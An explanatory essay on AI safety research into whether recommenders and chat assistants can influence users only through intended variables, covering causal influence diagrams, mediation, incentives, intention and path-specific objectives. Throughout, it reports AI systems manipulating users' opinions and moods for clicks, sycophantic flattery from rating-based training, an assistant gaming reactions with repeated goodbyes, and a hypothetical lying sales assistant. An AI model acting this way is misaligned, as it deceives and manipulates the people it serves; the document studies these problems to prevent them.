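# Whether an AI agent's influence on its users can be confined to the variables it is meant to care about

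## How an AI agent affects a user, and what counts as reward-relevant

A recommender system is software that picks what a person sees next, such as the posts in a social media feed, the next video, or the products at the top of a shop's page. Many recommenders learn from clicks, counting each one as a success and adjusting their choices to get more. Clicks count equally whether the recommender gets them by working out what the user already likes and showing that, or by showing things that change the user's tastes so that they become more predictable and easier to satisfy.

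Chatbots, tutors and shopping assistants can't serve people without changing them in some way. A good answer, for example, changes what someone believes. Some AI safety researchers therefore look for ways to let a system influence what its designers intend, such as how well informed the user is, without influencing anything else about the user. They disagree about whether this is possible and how to state the condition precisely.

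Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An *agent* (here the recommender) takes an *action* (showing an item) and receives a number, the *reward* (say, one for a click and zero otherwise). Training shifts the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions given what it observes, towards actions that bring more reward. The formal problem has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state, and a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) applies this framework to a recommender, where the state is the current user together with their history on the system, and the transition is a recommendation's effect on that state.

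The user is part of the environment that the agent acts on. *User state* means everything about the user that the agent's actions can change, such as beliefs, preferences, mood and habits. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Carey et al.) uses the simplest diagram of reinforcement learning as its introductory example. In that diagram, an action helps to produce a new state, and the reward depends on that new state. If the state is a user's state, the reward depends on what the action did to the user. A recommender can therefore earn reward by changing people, just as a warehouse robot earns it by moving boxes, without any malfunction. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying of such an algorithm that "it changes you in a way that makes you more predictable".

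A hypothetical example shows how the second route can bring more clicks. Suppose a recommender has ten posts to show a user who clicks on 50% of cookery posts and 40% of angry political posts. Ten cookery posts bring five clicks on average. But suppose three political posts in a row make the user angrier, and the user then clicks on 80% of political posts. Ten political posts then bring an average of 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.8 clicks, even though the first three bring fewer clicks than cookery posts would. An agent that maximizes only the next click will stay with cookery, while one that maximizes total clicks over all ten posts will learn to make the user angry.

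*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a similar simulation, in which a learning algorithm polarised simulated users early so that it could cater to their polarisation later. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) claims more generally that training over long horizons gives a system a direct incentive to shift what users want towards what is easy to supply. A *preference shift* is a change in what a user wants that is caused by the system's behaviour.

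It is uncertain how much of this happens in real feeds. Changing someone's tastes is slow and noisy, whereas showing people what they already like earns reward immediately, and the second effect may well be much larger than the first. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, who take manipulation to mean intentional and covert influence, consider it unclear whether current systems are manipulative. But a recommender can change people without any strategy or any representation of its own influence. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that several well-known algorithms treat the user's preferences as fixed, even though those preferences evolve in response to the recommendations.

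### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. If the graph also marks the variable that the agent chooses (the decision) and the one that it tries to make large (the utility, which here is the reward), it is a causal influence diagram. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw one for the click recommender. It has five variables:

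- original opinions → model of original opinions → posts to show
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts to show → influenced opinions
- posts to show → clicks
- influenced opinions → clicks

The recommender can't observe the user's original opinions directly, so it picks posts using a model of them. "Influenced opinions" are the ones the user holds after seeing the posts. For many purposes the diagram could omit the model, but it must keep the original and influenced opinions separate, because serving a taste and changing it are represented by different arrows. The recommender adapts to the user when information about the original opinions affects which posts it picks, while the user adapts to the recommender when those posts change the influenced opinions. A company that says its product is "optimising for user preferences" could be describing either process.

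What an arrow asserts is that the second variable would respond if somebody reached in and changed the first. Setting a variable by hand like this is an *intervention*, written do(X=x). A smaller model, also from Everitt and colleagues, has only posts D, opinion O and clicks U, and it consists of two equations:

O = f(D, e₁)

U = g(D, O, e₂)

The terms e₁ and e₂ stand for everything the model leaves out, and the recommender's policy sets D. The intervention do(D = apolitical) replaces the policy's rule for choosing D with the constant "apolitical" and leaves the functions f and g unchanged. Opinion becomes f(apolitical, e₁), which is the opinion this same user would have held after seeing apolitical posts.

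Intervening on a variable can separate effects that are mixed together in observational data. Suppose a platform's logs show that people who saw a lot of angry posts hold angry opinions. The posts may have made them angry, or they may have been angry already and the recommender, using its model of them, showed them angry posts. The graph contains both routes, and the logs alone don't separate their effects. If the platform runs an experiment in which it chooses posts at random, it removes the arrow into "posts to show", and any remaining difference in opinion between the groups comes from the posts.

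The agent can use a variable to gain reward only if it can affect the variable and the variable affects the reward. This rules out the original opinions, since no arrow leads from the posts back to them. Only the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on a directed path from the decision to the reward, which is the graphical criterion for what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive.

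Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. A graph shows which variables affect which, but not how strongly, so it cannot distinguish a weak incentive from a strong one. In the cookery example, the graph would look the same if the user needed three hundred political posts to become angrier instead of three, though the danger would be far smaller. Whoever draws the graph must also know the causal relationships beforehand. And graphs cope badly with causal relationships that change over time, which is a problem when the subject is a person.

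### Two senses of "reward-relevant"

One way to state the goal is that the agent may influence the user only through reward-relevant variables. This statement can be read in two ways, which lead to nearly opposite rules.

On the first reading, a variable is reward-relevant if the reward depends on it, directly or through other variables. These are the *rewarded variables*. On the second, a variable is reward-relevant if the designers mean the agent to serve or affect it. These are the *intended variables*. In the click recommender, the user's opinions are a rewarded variable because they affect clicks, but they are not an intended one. Everitt and colleagues say the designers in their example want posts adapted to each user's interests, without polarising content to make the user click more predictably. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* describes a system that exploits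 the gap between rewarded and intended variables as achieving what its designers "asked for but did not intend".

A rule that confined influence to variables that affect reward would not protect users from the click recommender. It would let the recommender influence their opinions, anger, loneliness and habit of opening the app at midnight, as long as each affects the number of clicks. The rule would forbid only influence on things that don't affect reward, which an agent has nothing to gain from influencing. It might still prevent some accidental harm, such as lost sleep that leaves clicks unchanged, but it would miss every case in which the agent gains reward by changing the user, and those cases prompted the original concern.

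The relevant question is therefore about intended variables, and it is harder for at least two reasons. First, some intended variables are part of the user's state. A news recommender that leaves its readers better informed has changed their beliefs, and it may change their politics too, so "do not touch the user's opinions" cannot be quite the right rule for it. Second, confining an agent to intended variables protects users only to the extent that the designers' intentions are good. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and defines the goal as increasing user engagement. If the designers intend engagement, an agent confined to intended variables is allowed to influence how much time people spend talking to it.

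### An assistant that its users rate

The second standard case is a chat assistant whose users rate its answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. One such signal can be the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users give. Designers want this signal to measure how good the answer was. But the user's mood also affects the rating, and the answer can change that mood as well as inform the user. In the graph, two paths therefore run from answer to rating, one through the quality of the answer and one through the user's mood.

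Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw, and their rating of the answer is its quality plus their mood. A frank answer scores 9 for quality and leaves the user's mood at 3, for a total of 12. A flattering answer scores 5 for quality and leaves the mood at 9, for a total of 14, so training favours flattery. If the mood is instead fixed at 5 for both answers, the frank answer wins by 14 to 10. Quality and mood are both rewarded variables, but only quality is an intended one, and the intervention shows that mood was deciding the outcome. As Ward and colleagues note, people have to read something before they rate it, so the incentive to influence them exists even in a single exchange, though it grows with longer ones.

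Production data suggest that real ratings are mixed in roughly this way. Nie and colleagues found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and often don't give one when the assistant asks a clarifying question early on. Models trained to predict users' reactions from such data gave too much weight to the sentiment of earlier turns and too little to the quality of the latest answer. The team judged these signals unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning and used them instead to rank candidate answers.

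A different Meta team did train on them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a model to predict whether a response would receive a heart-shaped "Love" reaction and gave that prediction a weight of 0.3 in training, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In a live randomized test, Love reactions were 28% higher than with a version that gave them no weight, but this was only an increase from 1 to about 1.28 per thousand messages. The helpfulness score fell by 16%. The tone grew more cheerful, and the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The assistant sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not finished.

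The goodbyes illustrate the difference between observing and intervening. Users often leave a heart as they close a conversation that went well, so a message with "bye" in it was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. A goodbye was mostly a sign of a satisfied user, but training turned it into a way to get hearts. Random assignment shows that the training caused the extra hearts, but nobody measured how the users felt. Some of the hearts may have gone to a warmer style that people liked, without any change in their mood.

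OpenAI had already met the problem at a larger scale. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In the company's early assessment, the user ratings were one of several changes that had together weakened the main reward signal. Before the release, some expert testers had been uneasy about the model, but OpenAI gave more weight to a small group of users who had tried it and liked it. Whether people like a model depends partly on their mood, so a model that has learned to lift their mood can also do better on this kind of test.

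There are several kinds of proposals for keeping an agent to its intended variables. Some would remove the agent's gain from changing the user, for example by scoring posts against a frozen model of the user's earlier tastes. Others leave the gain in place and limit how far ahead the agent plans, or how far it may move the user from some baseline. On another view, how the agent influences the user matters more than which variable it changes, so it may change someone's mind to any degree provided it does so through reasons and evidence. Sceptics reply that no list of permitted variables will be enough, whoever writes it. There is also a factual dispute, relevant to all these positions, about whether an agent with nothing to gain from influencing a user will influence them any less.

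## Three formal conditions on influence

A rule that an agent may influence its users "only through" the intended variables could restrict what the agent's actions cause, what it gains from, or what it is trying to do. The corresponding formal conditions are complete mediation, the absence of an instrumental control incentive, and the absence of intention. An agent can satisfy one condition and violate another, so a designer who promises that influence will run "only through" the intended variables has to specify which condition they mean.

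Let A be the agent's action, V the intended variables, and H everything else about the user that the action can change. If V includes part of the user's state, such as how much they know about the news, H excludes that part.

### Complete mediation

Suppose an app sends its readers short explainers about the news. The designers mean it to improve their knowledge, V, measured in points on a quiz. It also affects their interest in politics, H, measured on another scale. If a is the number of explainers per day, then:

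V = 3a

H = 2V + 0.5a

Each explainer adds three quiz points, and each quiz point adds two points of interest. Each explainer also adds half a point of interest that is unrelated to knowledge and might come from the habit of opening the app. Going from no explainers to one raises the quiz score V from 0 to 3 and interest H from 0 to 6.5. Of the increase in H, 2 × 3 = 6 comes through V and 0.5 comes from outside it.

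Complete mediation requires the part outside V to be zero. Let H(a, v) be the value H would have if the action were set to a and the intended variables to v. The condition is that H(a, v) = H(a′, v) for every user and all a, a′ and v. This means that changing the action while holding the intended variables fixed does not change the rest of the user. Kwon and Roth (2024), in *Testing Mechanisms*, call the same condition the "sharp null of full mediation" and use it to test whether a policy works through the mechanism economists suppose.

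The size of a violation is the *controlled direct effect*, which is the average change in H when the action changes and V does not:

CDE(v) = E[H(a′, v) − H(a, v)]

If every reader's quiz score is fixed at 3, one explainer still moves H from 6 to 6.5, so the controlled direct effect is 0.5, as it would be at any other score. The controlled direct effect is an average, so it can be zero even when complete mediation fails. For example, if explainers made half the readers a point more anxious and the other half a point calmer at the same level of knowledge, the average effect would be zero even though the app had changed every reader's anxiety.

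Complete mediation puts no limit on how much the agent changes people. If H were 200V, the app would still satisfy the condition. Whether the condition holds also depends heavily on what V contains. Kwon and Roth reanalysed a trial in which cognitive behavioural therapy for new mothers affected their later economic outcomes. The original researchers had suggested two mechanisms: a grandmother was more often present in the home, and relationships with husbands improved. Kwon and Roth rejected the hypothesis that either mechanism alone explained the whole effect, but could not reject the hypothesis that the two together did. An economist can reasonably add mechanisms until the data fit, but a designer can't extend V in the same way, because adding "the habit of opening the app" would make the mediation complete even though the app was not meant to create that habit.

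### Hidden causes and the obvious test

One test for complete mediation is to check whether H still differs with A among users with the same V. If it doesn't, H is statistically independent of A given V. *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs, 2026) explains why this test can give the wrong answer when V and H share an unmeasured cause, even if the company assigns the explainers at random.

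Suppose half the readers are curious people (C = 1) and half are not (C = 0), and the app tosses a coin to decide whether each reader gets one explainer or none. Curiosity raises both quiz scores and interest in politics:

V = 3A + 3C

H = 2V + 4C

Complete mediation holds here, since A does not appear in the equation for H. But an incurious reader who got the explainer scores 3 on the quiz and has H = 6, while a curious reader who got nothing also scores 3 and has H = 10. Comparing readers with equal scores therefore matches incurious readers with curious ones, and the explainer seems to reduce interest in politics by 4 points. Statisticians call this collider bias, because the arrows from A and C collide at V.

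The test can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real direct effect, which is worse for a safety test. If the true equation were H = 2V + 4A + 4C, the explainer would have a direct effect of 4 points. But both kinds of reader with a score of 3 would have H = 10, so the test would not detect it.

Huber and colleagues use the same test but take independence of H from A given V as support for two claims at once, that mediation is complete and that no hidden cause links V and H. If the test fails, it doesn't show which claim is false. They also have to assume that exact cancellations like the one in the last example never occur.

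Kwon and Roth's test allows for hidden causes. One of the experiments they reanalysed took place in Saudi Arabia, where most men underestimate how many other men accept women working outside the home. The experimenters told some of the men the true figure, then offered all of them the chance to sign their wives up for a job-search service. The wives of the informed men later applied for more jobs. If the information affected applications only through the sign-ups, it made no difference to applications in couples who would have made the same choice about the service either way. If learning the figure also never puts a man off signing up, the information can only move couples out of the group that didn't sign up. The share of all couples who didn't sign up but in which the wife applied for jobs anyway therefore cannot rise.

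The data conflicted with complete mediation. Kwon and Roth estimate that, among women whose husbands would not have signed up in either case, the information led at least 11% to apply for jobs. A company that randomized its assistant's behaviour could use the same kind of test to check for influence outside V, provided it could sort V into a limited number of values. It would not have to measure every trait of its users.

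### Path-specific effects

Holding V fixed isolates the influence that goes around V, but it can't isolate the influence that goes through V, since V has to change for that influence to occur. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, solved this by intervening on the arrows of the causal graph instead of its variables. The method takes a baseline action, an alternative action, and a set of paths of interest. The change from baseline to alternative propagates only along those paths, and every other arrow carries the value it would have carried under the baseline.

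In symbols, let a₀ be the baseline, a the alternative and g the chosen set of arrows. Each variable in the graph is a function f(P, Q, e), where P stands for the direct causes whose arrows are in g, Q for the direct causes whose arrows are not, and e for everything outside the model. Replace each function with f(P, Q(a₀), e), where Q(a₀) is the value that Q would have under the baseline. If Y_g(a) is the value of the outcome Y under action a in this altered model, then:

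path-specific effect of a on Y along g = Y_g(a) − Y(a₀)

For the assistant that its users rate, the baseline is the frank answer (quality 9, mood 3) and the alternative is the flattering one (quality 5, mood 9). Switching to flattery changes the rating by (5 + 3) − 12 = −4 along the path through quality and by (9 + 9) − 12 = +6 along the path through mood, for a total effect of +2. Some researchers propose training agents only on the effects along chosen paths, an approach called path-specific objectives.

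The two effects add up to the total because the rating is a plain sum, but they may not when causes interact. Suppose that an explainer's alarming tone stirs up readers more if they understand the subject, so that H = 2V + 0.5a + aV, with V = 3a as before. One explainer now raises H from 0 to 9.5. The effect through knowledge is 6, and the effect outside it, with knowledge kept at its baseline of 0, is 0.5. The remaining 3 points come from the tone and the knowledge acting together. If we instead start with a reader who gets the explainer and remove only its direct influence, leaving the quiz score at 3, H falls by 3.5. A designer who promises to keep influence outside V below one point therefore meets that limit only under the first calculation.

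Path-specific effects are also hard to measure. To find the effect through quality, we need to know what mood this user would have been in after an answer they never read. Pearl discusses the same difficulty for a drug whose side effects make patients take aspirin, where we would have to observe the same patients both treated and untreated. Extra assumptions about what causes the mediator can solve this problem for a simple split into direct and indirect effects. The requirements for paths in general are much stricter. Pearl gives a graph with four variables in which no amount of observational data would determine the effect, even if no two of the variables shared a hidden cause.

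### Instrumental control incentives

Complete mediation describes the effects of actions, whoever or whatever chooses them. An instrumental control incentive also depends on what the agent is rewarded for. Let a* be the action that an optimal policy picks, and let X(a′) be the value that X would have taken under some other action a′. Write U(a*, X(a′)) for the utility the agent would get if it took a* but X behaved as though it had taken a′. In the definition of Everitt and colleagues, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is an a′ such that

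E[U(a*, X(a′))] ≠ E[U(a*, X(a*))]

given what the agent observes when it acts. In Pearl's terms, this asks whether the action has an effect on utility along the paths through X.

In the example of the recommender with ten posts to show, ten political posts brought 6.8 clicks on average by making the user angry. If the user had instead been in the calm mood that ten cookery posts would have produced, the same political posts would have brought 4 clicks, because a calm user clicks on 40% of political posts. Because the two click counts differ, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's anger.

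Under the graphical criterion, which requires no numbers, such an incentive is possible only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. The path is necessary because the two expectations are equal without it. If no directed path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent does, so replacing X(a*) with X(a′) changes nothing. If no directed path leads from X to the utility, then changing X can't change the utility.

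For the other half of the proof, Everitt and colleagues build a model to fit any diagram that has such a path. The decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything off the path is always 0. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X took the value it would have under decision 0, the utility would be 0, so the agent has an incentive on X. This shows only that a path produces the incentive for some numbers, whereas a missing path rules it out for all of them.

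An older concept, the intervention incentive, covered every variable that an agent would benefit from setting. Carey and colleagues object that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. Requiring a path from the agent's decision to the variable removes such cases. *MONA* (2025) applies this criterion to agents that act over many steps. It proves that, at each action, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward, while an agent trained by MONA's method has an incentive to influence only the state and rewards of the current step.

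The first half of the proof implies that any influence that increases the agent's reward acts through rewarded variables. The theory therefore predicts that the click recommender will manipulate users, meaning that it will change their opinions to get more clicks. This assumes the recommender is good enough at its task to find that strategy.

The condition for intended variables is that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on any part of the user's state outside V. Rewarding only an intended variable doesn't guarantee this. For example, a tutor might be rewarded for the student's exam score, which is exactly what its designers want to raise. If frightened students study more, there is a causal path from the tutor's messages through fear and hours of study to the score, so the tutor has an instrumental control incentive on the student's fear.

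### Intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from an everyday test. You intended an outcome if you wouldn't have bothered to act had your action made no difference to it. They give three definitions. An agent intended an *action* if it had at least one alternative and none had higher expected utility. It intends to *affect* a variable O by doing a if, once O is guaranteed the value it would have had under a, some alternative a′ is at least as good:

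E[U(a)] ≤ E[U(a′, O(a))]

Agents often act for several reasons, so O may be a set of variables, but the set must be minimal, meaning it contains no unnecessary variables. Finally, an agent intends to *bring about* a particular value of O if it intends to affect O and that value is the best one it thinks possible. A surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend to bring about the patient's death.

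The formula for intention resembles the one for incentives, except that it keeps the variable and changes the agent's action, rather than the reverse. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a recommender gains three clicks by showing long articles but loses one because they bore the reader, for a net gain of two. It has an instrumental control incentive on boredom, since it would gain three clicks if the same articles left the reader as fresh as before. But it doesn't intend the boredom. If the reader were going to be bored anyway, showing short articles would lose one click relative to the start, which is worse than gaining two.

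Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the central idea but reject the definition of bringing about an outcome. Their example is a recommender that earns reward whenever a video plays, and a user who sometimes falls asleep with the app open. Sleep is the best possible result for the recommender, though nothing it does can cause it. Under the 2018 definition, it intends the user to "watch" only when they fall asleep, which gets things backwards. Ward and colleagues instead define intention for particular outcomes in particular circumstances. Policy π intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome belongs to a minimal set Y of outcomes, each in its own minimal set of circumstances, such that

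E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

for some alternative policy π̂. They prove that an agent can intentionally cause only what it believes it can affect.

They also prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive. If no directed path runs from the decision through a variable to the utility, the agent cannot intend any value of that variable. If such a path exists, the agent has that intention in at least one model that fits the diagram. A designer who removes every such path therefore rules out both the intention and the incentive.

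Where the path remains, the verdict depends on the modeller's choices, including the set of alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with having no job, he intends both results, but compared with another job at the same pay, he intends only to impress her. The choice of alternatives can also decide whether a recommender counts as exploiting its users. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender whose user likes either comedy or drama but will also watch anything addictive. Matching the user's taste and showing addictive videos both get a view every time. If we add a variable for craving, which only addictive videos produce, there is no instrumental control incentive on it, because matching works equally well without craving. An agent that shows addictive videos does intend the craving if we compare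 it with one that always shows drama. If the alternatives include the matching policy, the agent doesn't intend the craving, because matching is already just as good without fixing any variables, so the minimal set is empty.

Another choice is how finely to divide the variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that someone diverts onto a man, whose body stops it before it reaches five others. If "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are separate variables, whoever diverts the trolley intends the first but not the second, whereas if they are one variable, that person intends the death. A recommender that keeps people clicking by agitating them could likewise count as intending their alertness but not their distress, provided the diagram separates the two and only alertness leads to clicks.

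Since a trained network's intentions are not written down anywhere, Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, which is to guarantee the outcome an agent may intend and see whether its behaviour changes. They tried this on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. When told to get the user to say "banana", GPT-4 dropped hints about yellow fruit. It stopped once the user had said the word, but carried on when the user said "apple" instead, which fits an intention to elicit "banana". In a case that was harder to interpret, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence alerted it to what the text was about or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Guaranteeing an outcome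 for a language model means changing the prompt, which can affect much more than whether the outcome is guaranteed.

### How the conditions come apart

An agent can change users in ways outside V even if it has no incentive to do so. The first news app, with H = 2V + 0.5a, is an example if its reward is the quiz score. Interest in politics then has no arrow leading to the reward, so the app has no instrumental control incentive on it and cannot intend to change it. But complete mediation fails, because each explainer still adds half a point of interest independently of knowledge. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* acknowledges that a policy with no incentive on part of the state may still systematically affect that part as a side effect.

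An agent can foresee a side effect without intending it. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, because he wouldn't light the fire if the money were coming anyway. But he would still light it if the car were certain to be destroyed without it, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. The formal definition excludes the wider legal notion of indirect intent, which includes almost certain side effects. An assistant that keeps people up late could therefore satisfy the condition while predicting their lost sleep perfectly. Whether such side effects matter depends on stability, meaning how easily the user's state is harmed by actions not aimed at it.

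The reverse is also possible. Suppose a shopping assistant is allowed to influence V, customers' beliefs about a vacuum cleaner, and affects H, their desire to buy it, only through V. Mediation is then complete. But if the assistant earns a commission on sales, its words affect its reward through customers' beliefs and desire, so it has an instrumental control incentive on H even if everything it says is true. A strict ban on incentives outside V would therefore rule out an honest salesperson on commission.

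A dishonest assistant can meet all three conditions. Suppose the strength of the customer's desire is H = 2V, where V is how good the customer thinks the machine is. Telling the truth would give V = 3 and H = 6, but the assistant lies about the motor, which gives V = 5 and H = 10. With beliefs fixed, the assistant's words make no further difference to desire, so mediation is as complete as before. If its reward is now a survey of how good customers think the machine is, taken before they decide whether to buy, desire no longer affects reward. The assistant then has no incentive to change desire and no intention to do so. It meets the conditions despite the lie because it aims only to change V, which it was allowed to influence.

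The natural fix is to permit influence on the accuracy of beliefs rather than on the beliefs themselves. The lie would then count as damage to the intended variable. But complete mediation would no longer hold, even for an honest assistant. A customer who overrates the machine by two points and one who underrates it by two points have equally accurate beliefs, yet the first wants it more. What the assistant says therefore still affects what people want when accuracy is held fixed. A list of permitted variables can include someone's beliefs without specifying how an agent may change them. Those who would judge influence by whether it works through reasons and evidence start from this difficulty.

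## The case for removing the incentive

Designers who can't say how an agent should change someone's beliefs can still try to ensure that it gains nothing by changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt argue for this approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Writing a better reward, the usual response to a bad one, would require designers to specify which preferences users ought to have. Even if they managed that, the agent would have an incentive to push people towards those preferences. Farquhar and colleagues would prefer an agent with no systematic incentive to push people in any direction.

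Ward and colleagues argue that better supervision leaves an agent's incentive to deceive in place. They consider giving the people who rate the agent a second AI system as an adviser, which might point out an error in a convincing summary. The ratings still depend on what those people believe, and the agent still influences those beliefs, so it keeps its incentive to deceive them and gains one to deceive the adviser.

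### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the environment *delicate* if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily harm it. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs. A reward can be hard to specify for any of five reasons:

- There may be no defensible ranking. A company that scored its users' political views from worst to best would be doing something wrong whatever scores it chose.
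- There may be a ranking that nobody trusts the designers to describe.
- The designers may be unable to enforce the reward. If the delicate state is the program that computes the reward, an agent that rewrites the program can also delete the penalty for rewriting it.
- The reward may be illegal. Paying a trading agent to move a share price could amount to market manipulation.
- The designers may want a division of labour. Judges, for example, may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

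Leaving the delicate state out of the reward formula isn't enough, since the click recommender's formula doesn't mention opinions either.

The rest of the environment is *robust* state, which the agent may use freely in pursuit of reward. In their recommender experiment, Farquhar and colleagues treat users' tastes as delicate but their loyalty to the platform as robust, since they see nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. Someone worried about compulsive use would treat loyalty as delicate too. Designers therefore still have to make an ethical judgement about which parts of a person are off limits, though they don't have to decide what those parts should be like.

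Removing the incentive protects a state only if the state is stable, meaning that accidents rarely harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to code on a website that makes people type "Delete my_repo" before deleting it. This step prevents accidental deletion but not sabotage, because a saboteur can type the phrase too. Their method is meant for cases like this, where accidents are already unlikely and the remaining danger is an agent with a reason to do harm.

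### How the path-specific objective works

Ordinary training credits an action with all the reward that follows from it. A path-specific objective leaves out any reward that arrives by way of the delicate state. To calculate it, the designers:

1. divide the state of the environment into a delicate part Z and a robust part S;
2. choose a default action a₀, and a policy that they assume the agent will follow afterwards;
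3. estimate Z(a₀), the values that the delicate part would take from then on if the agent took the default action;
4. score each possible action a by U(a, Z(a₀)), which is the total reward if a had its normal effects on everything else while the delicate part behaved as though the agent had chosen a₀.

The recommender has ten posts to show, and the whole sequence can be treated as one action. If the default is ten cookery posts, the calculation uses a reader who stays calm. Cookery then scores 5 clicks and politics scores 4, rather than the 6.8 it would actually bring, so the recommender shows cookery. The path-specific effect is this score minus the reward under the default action, but subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change their order.

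Training on this score is equivalent to ordinary training in a world whose causal graph lacks the arrows to the delicate state from the agent's action and from the robust state. If only the arrow from the action were cut, the agent could still influence the delicate state through the robust state. For example, a recommender could lengthen people's visits, which is a change in the robust state, and the longer visits could change their tastes. With both sets of arrows removed, the graphical criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on the delicate state.

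The choice of default matters. Suppose the designers choose ten political posts as the default because the old feed used to show them. The reader in the calculation then becomes angry after three posts, whatever the recommender does. Political posts score 6.8 again, and cookery scores 5, assuming anger doesn't affect its score. The recommender therefore shows politics, and the real reader gets angry. The recommender has no incentive to cause this anger, but it is choosing the best posts for an imagined reader who gets angry anyway. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend taking the default from a hypothetical policy that the designers trust.

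They describe three ways to fill in the delicate state, which require different kinds of knowledge about users:

| Method | Tastes assumed when scoring a post | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Those that a trusted policy would have produced | A good simulation of users under that policy |
| State baseline | Those that a rule predicts from current tastes | Knowledge of how tastes tend to change on their own |
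| Fixed state | Current or initial tastes, unchanged | A record of those tastes, and reason to expect little change |

Suppose a reader's interest in football rises during every World Cup. A fixed state recorded beforehand misses the rise, so the recommender shows too little football. A state baseline can include the rise as a rule, and a policy baseline can reproduce it by simulating a reader who is shown, for example, randomly chosen posts. In all three methods, the estimate of the reader's tastes must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. If the company measured "fixed" tastes with a survey after the posts went out, the incentive to change tastes would return.

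Experiments can measure the objective when the agent's effects last a single step, but generally not when they last several. For example, a post can make someone visit more often, which adds clicks directly and also changes their tastes because they see more posts. The objective counts the clicks from the extra visits, but as if the person had the tastes they would have had without those visits. Nobody can observe that combination, so designers have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions. An inaccurate estimate can make the agent choose poor posts, but it doesn't bring back the incentive to change tastes, because the estimate stays the same whatever the agent does. This is an advantage over a penalty for changing users, since an agent can exploit any error in how the designers measure the change.

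### Ice cream and a simulated feed

In the first experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent in a small simulated world has to reach an ice-cream cone. The long path always works, but the ice cream melts on the way, so the agent earns only 1. The short path runs beside a river and would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself. A standard agent does this, then takes the short path and earns 10. The path-specific agent scores its actions as though the person always stayed on the short path. On that assumption the short path earns zero, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1.

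The low score is intentional. If the designers could set a penalty of 11 for the shove, barging would score −1 in total and the standard agent would also take the long path. A penalty would therefore work in a case this simple, but the example stands in for cases where nobody can set one.

Farquhar and colleagues then gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It occasionally knocked the person into the river by accident, then took the short path because it was clear. Its average reward was 1.43. If each shove reduced the reward by 11, the average would be 0.9, and an agent that kept to the long path after an accident would average even less. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable, because the agent responds to the world as it is. It is less comforting when the delicate state is someone's mood, because an assistant that had made a user anxious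 by accident could then benefit from the anxiety.

Their other experiment uses an existing simulation of a content feed, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each type of user has some probability of clicking on each type of article. Showing users an article makes them slightly more interested in its topic, whether or not they click, and a click makes them more likely to return. A population of neural networks learns which articles to show. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst-scoring ones. This selection favours networks that make their users more predictable, because ten steps is long enough for the benefits to show up in the scores.

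Farquhar and colleagues changed only the score used for selection. They computed it as though tastes had stayed where they started (fixed state), as though each user's favourite topic had become slightly more attractive at every step (state baseline), or as though users had seen random recommendations (policy baseline). Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in tastes, and the policy baseline did slightly better. All three were about as accurate as the ordinary system. Users' loyalty wasn't part of the delicate state, so it changed as fast as before, as intended. The extra calculations added less than 15% to training time.

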